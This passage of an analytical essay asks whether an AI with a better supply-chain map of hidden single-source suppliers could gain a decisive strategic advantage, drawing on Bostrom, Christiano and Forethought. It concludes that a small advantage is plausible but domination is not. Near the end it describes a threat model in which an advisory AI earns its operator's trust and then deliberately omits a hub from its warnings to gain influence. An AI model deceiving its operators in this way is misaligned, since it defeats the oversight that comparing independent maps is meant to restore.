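| Investors | Capital and the ability to sell short | At least 24 years | Probably other investors using the method |
| Japan's government | Legal control over exports | About six months for hydrogen fluoride | Export approvals and Korean substitutes |

Ericsson and Samsung both knew whom they depended on, so they would have learned little from a better supplier map. Ericsson needed its managers to hear about the fire sooner, and Samsung needed a reason to stop a production line and test another chemical. Knowing about the link was valuable to investors, but they also needed news about the customer to know when to trade.

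Nokia's gain depended on Ericsson responding slowly. If both companies had asked for spare chips on the same day, they would have had to split the supply. Toyota's lead in the 2021 chip shortage likewise came largely from stocking up before its competitors did.

Investors could use their knowledge of a hub for years without drawing attention to it, but a government that refuses an export licence immediately shows customers that they need another supplier. Nexperia, for example, was still building replacement capacity outside China a year after China's four-week export ban.

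Japan's control was most damaging where South Korea could build a replacement quickly. Japan might have had far more power over EUV photoresist, which was much harder to replace. But Samsung could still buy it from Belgium, so the dispute does not show what would have happened if Japan had persuaded Belgium to stop those sales too.

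## Whether an AI with a better map would hold a positional advantage

Nokia gained from a hub's failure because it had money to buy spare chips, and Japan's government could use its hubs because it had legal control over exports. A better map would not by itself give an AI either. For the map to bring a positional advantage, meaning a gain beyond what its holder's size and resources would give, five conditions have to hold:

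- The AI finds hubs that others miss.
- Its rivals do not have an equally good map.
- The AI or its operator can act on the knowledge.
- Customers cannot replace the hub before the AI or its operator has taken the gain.
- The AI does not depend on the same hubs itself.

If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold 33% of the time (0.8⁵). In practice, the conditions affect one another. For example, an action that brings a large gain is more likely to alert rivals.

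### The case for a large advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the largest possible lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and general superiority great enough for "complete world domination". According to Katja Grace's summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom thought an AI project would reach this point if it got far enough ahead of the next one. Leading technology projects have usually been a few months to a few years ahead of their followers, which could be enough if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in less time.

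*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which such an advantage would come from new weapons and other technologies. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that the advantage could instead be economic, because AI could make large economies grow faster than small ones. A country with more than half of world output might then eventually produce nearly all of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that a nation's power will depend on how many advanced chips it has, because each chip can run AI agents that do skilled work.

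*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulated two competing economies thousands of times. In some runs, the follower copied the leader's technology and caught up. In others, the leader's income from AI paid for more hardware and wider use, and the gap kept growing. The gap could grow even if AI did not speed up its own development.

These arguments rest on growth, weapons and chips, not supply-chain maps, but a map could add to such a lead. A company or country that suffered fewer stoppages would have more income to reinvest. Searching is also cheap. At the highest cost that Long and colleagues report, an AI could ask one question about each of Toyota's 13,000 Japanese suppliers for less than $6,000. A human team would struggle to do this once, but an AI could repeat it every week for about $300,000 a year.

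A hidden hub may also be underpriced. In a comment on Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought the most realistic ways for a small group to suddenly become dominant involved an abrupt change in the importance of some resource. A firm that already owned the resource would gain enormously. Christiano thought this unlikely on a world scale, but a smaller version happens whenever a shortage reveals that an industry depends on one obscure plant.

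### Finding hubs that others miss

An AI would probably find some hubs that human planners have missed, but it couldn't read unpublished contracts. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, says governments need a forensic study of their strengths and weaknesses in AI, but that much of the necessary information is sparse or scattered.

Private records would help an AI more than faster searching would. A carmaker's AI could read the carmaker's own contracts, and a government might be able to demand those of many companies. A business that sold AI agents to a carmaker, its tier-1 suppliers and their chipmakers could in principle combine records that nobody has put together. Its customers would probably forbid this, since many suppliers were reluctant to name their sources even to Toyota.

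### How long rivals would lack the same map

A lead in mapping software may not last long. According to the Austrian research institute oiip's *The Great AI Game*, open models have consistently closed the gap with the best models within months. Most AI companies also sell access to their models, so competing carmakers could rent the same one and would probably find many of the same hubs. Grace notes that an AI could be more capable than all of humanity and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because its copies might work for different owners.

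A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong thought rivals might copy too slowly to catch up, because leaks and spying happen at human speed. If the leader were advancing 100 times faster than normal, a rival six months behind would be missing 50 years of ordinary progress.

This argument works well for science, where there is always more to discover, but less well for a supply-chain map, which can only improve until it is complete. A rival that finds the same hubs six months later has caught up on that point, however much better the leader's AI has become. The leader's advantage then depends on what it did during those six months.

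### Acting on the knowledge

In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. The term comes from *Weaponized Interdependence*, in which the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) distinguish two ways a state can use a hub. It can collect the information that passes through the hub (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from the hub (the chokepoint effect).

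In their account, a state can use a hub to gather information or exclude others only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and suitable laws and agencies. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. By 2016, some 11,000 financial institutions depended on it. SWIFT is based near Brussels, but the European Union's financial powers were so fragmented that it could control the service only when all its members agreed on sanctions. The United States had stronger financial agencies and could use SWIFT for both purposes, provided its allies agreed.

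On the internet, the United States had the panopticon effect without the chokepoint effect, even though the hubs were on its own territory. Much of the world's traffic passed through American companies, and American law let the government collect data from them, but no American agency could order those companies to cut other countries off.

An AI that pieced together a supply network from public records would be in a weaker position still. It would have some of the information that a state gets from controlling a hub, but it couldn't refuse anyone supplies. Farrell and Newman wrote about states, but a company that owns a hub also has some power over its customers. As *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out, it can decide whom to supply first and on what terms. An outsider with a good map can only buy the product, reserve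 future output or try to invest in the supplier.

These options can still be valuable. Suppose a plant sells $100 million of a part each year, and its customers need the part to make $20 billion of products a year. Losing the part for 270 days would cost them about $14.8 billion of output. If the plant's owner instead doubled the price for 270 days, they would pay only $74 million more. The owner therefore has much more bargaining power than one would expect from the plant's sales.

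An AI that recognised early that a plant was a single-source hub could advise its operator to invest in the plant or sign a long contract for its output. But the owner might refuse to sell or understand the plant's value better than the AI did. Governments can also intervene later, as the Dutch government did at Nexperia seven years after Wingtech bought the company.

### How long the gain could last

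A hub gives its holder power only until customers have a replacement. Suppose supplies stop and customers have enough stock for 60 days. They start work on a replacement the same day, and it takes 330 days, about as long as Nexperia China said it needed to rebuild its wafer supply. The customers have neither stock nor a replacement from day 60 to day 330, so the window is 270 days. In general:

window = replacement time − head start − days of stock

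The head start is the number of days customers have already spent on the replacement when supplies stop. If the result is negative, there is no window.

| Customers' head start | Stock | Window |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 270 days |
| 120 days | 60 days | 150 days |
| None | 180 days | 150 days |
| 120 days | 180 days | 30 days |
| 150 days | 180 days | None |

A day of extra stock shortens the window as much as a day of earlier warning. If customers can get half of what they need elsewhere, 60 days of stock lasts 120 days and the window falls to 210 days. Customers that receive the part inside a finished component may take 30 days to work out what is missing, which would lengthen the window to 300 days.

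A manufacturer could benefit from the window without controlling the hub by holding 330 days of stock while its competitors hold 60. If the hub has a 2% chance each year of a 330-day stoppage, competitors lose an average of 5.4 days of output a year (0.02 × 270) and the manufacturer loses none. Ten such hubs would raise the average loss to as much as 54 days a year, a very large advantage for the manufacturer. This is probably the best argument for a map that covers thousands of parts.

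But the ten-hub figure assumes that competitors learn nothing. After the first long stoppage, they would start looking for other hubs and buying more stock, as Toyota did after 2011. The manufacturer's orders might also alert them, since a supplier asked for almost a year's worth of an obscure part may raise its price or tell other customers.

Open use of a hub attracts even more attention. Farrell and Newman expect users to stay in a network until the costs exceed the benefits, and then to look for ways out. Before the First World War, Britain's central place in trade, finance and insurance gave its planners an unusually good view of how strategic goods moved around the world. Britain also dominated the undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. A century later, an American decision to cut off the Chinese company ZTE seems to have made China's government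 reconsider its dependence on foreign chips.

Writers disagree about how long such power lasts. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls concentrated control of the inputs to a general-purpose technology a durable form of economic power. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* describes it as changing over time, and strongest while customers are still testing alternatives. How long it lasts depends on the hub. ASML has had no competitor in EUV machines for years, but the industry already knows this, so a better map would reveal little. Many hidden hubs make cheap parts that others could learn to make, so they would probably lose their power sooner once customers noticed them.

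### What the AI itself depends on

An AI needs chips, data centres and electricity, so it depends on a supply chain that also has hubs. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 companies and research groups that provide AI models. They ran monthly web searches covering November 2022 to October 2026 and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. After they removed duplicates and rarely mentioned names, the map had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links, which included investments and partnerships as well as supply relationships.

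Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most links. The foundry TSMC ranked as the furthest upstream. Hardware was the most concentrated part of the map. It included 740 companies, but its links were as concentrated as if 18 companies shared them equally.

The map is fairly accurate about what it includes. The researchers tried to check 50 relationships by hand. They found 45 correct in every detail and one with the wrong status, and could not check the other four. But about 80% of the relationships in a given month appeared in only one document, so the researchers could easily have missed many others. They also say that they could not see private deals and that coverage is best near the large model providers.

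The map is less reliable for finding hubs. Cen and colleagues looked for chokepoints by counting each organisation's links to groups other than its own. In hardware, Nvidia had 165 such links, while TSMC had 27 and ranked eighth, behind Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Yet TSMC makes most of the advanced processors that these companies and Nvidia design. The upstream ranking also left out organisations with few recorded links, which could include a small maker of an essential material.

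An AI company that tried to exploit someone else's dependence would therefore be vulnerable too, and might not know where. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* notes that countries that dominate a key input will keep leverage over the leaders in AI even if they are not leaders themselves. Forethought accepts that no country could make advanced chips alone without a large loss of output in the short term. It imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, and argues that a country with more than half of world output might accept that loss in order to dominate later.

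An AI can keep running for years on chips its operator already has, provided it has power and spare parts, so its dependence on new chips would hardly limit a gain that took 270 days. But that dependence would be a serious obstacle to the long period of growth that a decisive advantage requires, because other countries could stop supplying the machines and materials for more chips.

### Whom the AI serves

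An AI with a better map could help a company buy, stock and invest before its competitors. The company already has contracts and money, so it can act on the map at once, but it has to obey governments. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of AI, even while American forces were using Anthropic's model. An AI company with such a map would still be vulnerable to a decision like that.

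A government's AI could have the best map, because officials can combine public information with tax, customs and company records. The government could also restrict exports from hubs on its own territory, though its exporters might object to losing customers. It would need other governments' agreement to control hubs abroad. Judged on the five conditions, a government with many hubs at home and few dependencies abroad has the strongest position, but much of that strength comes from territory and law rather than from the AI.

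An AI pursuing its own aims would have no property or legal authority unless people gave it some. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI as a centre of power alongside states, businesses and people, but finds that AI's power so far comes mostly from influencing what people believe. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses an arrangement in which AIs would act through corporations. A human owner would have little reason to let an AI use the corporation's assets for goals the owner didn't share.

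Such an AI might instead use its map to influence the people it advises. In the discussion of Grace's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that an AI could take over by advising one side in a human conflict. A purchasing adviser whose warnings kept proving correct would gain trust, and its operator might stop checking its advice. Planners can check a warning about a hub with the suppliers concerned, but a hub that the AI had deliberately left out would be much harder to notice. Comparing maps from several independently built systems would make such omissions easier to detect.

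None of these three kinds of AI would be likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage from a map alone. In the same post, Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. In Forethought's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI starts with $1 trillion of factories and machines. It would have to double them every month for nine months to exceed the $400 trillion that everyone else owns. Knowing where the hubs are could prevent some delays, but it would not make factories multiply that fast.

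A smaller advantage is quite plausible. A company with a better map could avoid several months of lost production, and a government with one could negotiate from a stronger position until other countries found new suppliers. Either advantage could be worth billions of dollars without letting the company or government prevail over everyone else.

### Using the map to remove hubs

Planners can use the same map to protect production, which requires fewer of the five conditions. The map has to be right about the hub, and the buyer has to be able to change its orders or stocks. Competitors can have the same map, and no one needs legal control over the supplier.

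The plant in the earlier example has a 2% annual chance of a long stoppage, 60 days of stock and a replacement time of 330 days. A buyer that does nothing loses an average of 5.4 days of output a year, or 54 days over ten years. If it starts work on a second source today, the output it would lose in a stoppage falls by one day every day, from 270 days to zero. Its average loss over that period is about 2 days in total. If a day's output is worth $1 million, the second source is worth roughly $52 million over the ten years. This assumes that the new plant is large enough to take over and would not stop for the same reason as the old one.

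Acting early also helps in larger contests. Sytsma finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the economic gap is small than by trying to stop a leader that is already far ahead. Sytsma's model assumes AI can perfectly replace human workers, so its results are a guide to the general pattern, not a forecast.

Developers have begun to build AI systems for this kind of planning. *Flowr* (2026) describes one with seven agents that watch for signs of disruption, work out which suppliers it might affect across several tiers, and recommend a response. *AutoMARS* (2026) proposes agents that compare the risks of different supply-chain locations, which could help a buyer avoid putting its second source in the same earthquake zone as its first.

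Sharing the map makes it more useful for defence, whereas anyone hoping to exploit a hub has a reason to keep the map secret. Manufacturers that learn they depend on the same plant could split the cost of a second one. They do not all need to see the whole map. A trade body or public agency could tell a manufacturer that two of its suppliers share a source, without naming the source or revealing anyone's prices. The manufacturer could then ask both suppliers for a plan to separate their supplies. This would protect most trade secrets, though a well-informed buyer might guess the source.

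Governments can use a map to decide where public money would help most. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* argues that a country's digital independence should mean being able to change suppliers and keep essential services running, rather than making everything at home. By that standard, a government could leave most hubs alone and focus on those whose customers would run out of stock long before they could qualify a replacement. For a cheap material that keeps well, a larger stock may be enough. For a complex chip, the government might pay part of the cost of qualifying a second production line.

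However, widespread use of the same software could create new hubs. Suppose five manufacturers each buy a fifth of a plant's output, and their AI planners all choose the same backup plant, which has spare capacity equal to 30% of the first plant's output. Each manufacturer's plan looks sound because the backup could supply any one of them. But if the main plant stopped, all five would turn to the backup at once, and it could meet only 30% of their needs. To prevent this, the planners would have to record how much capacity each buyer had reserved, as well as which plants had qualified.
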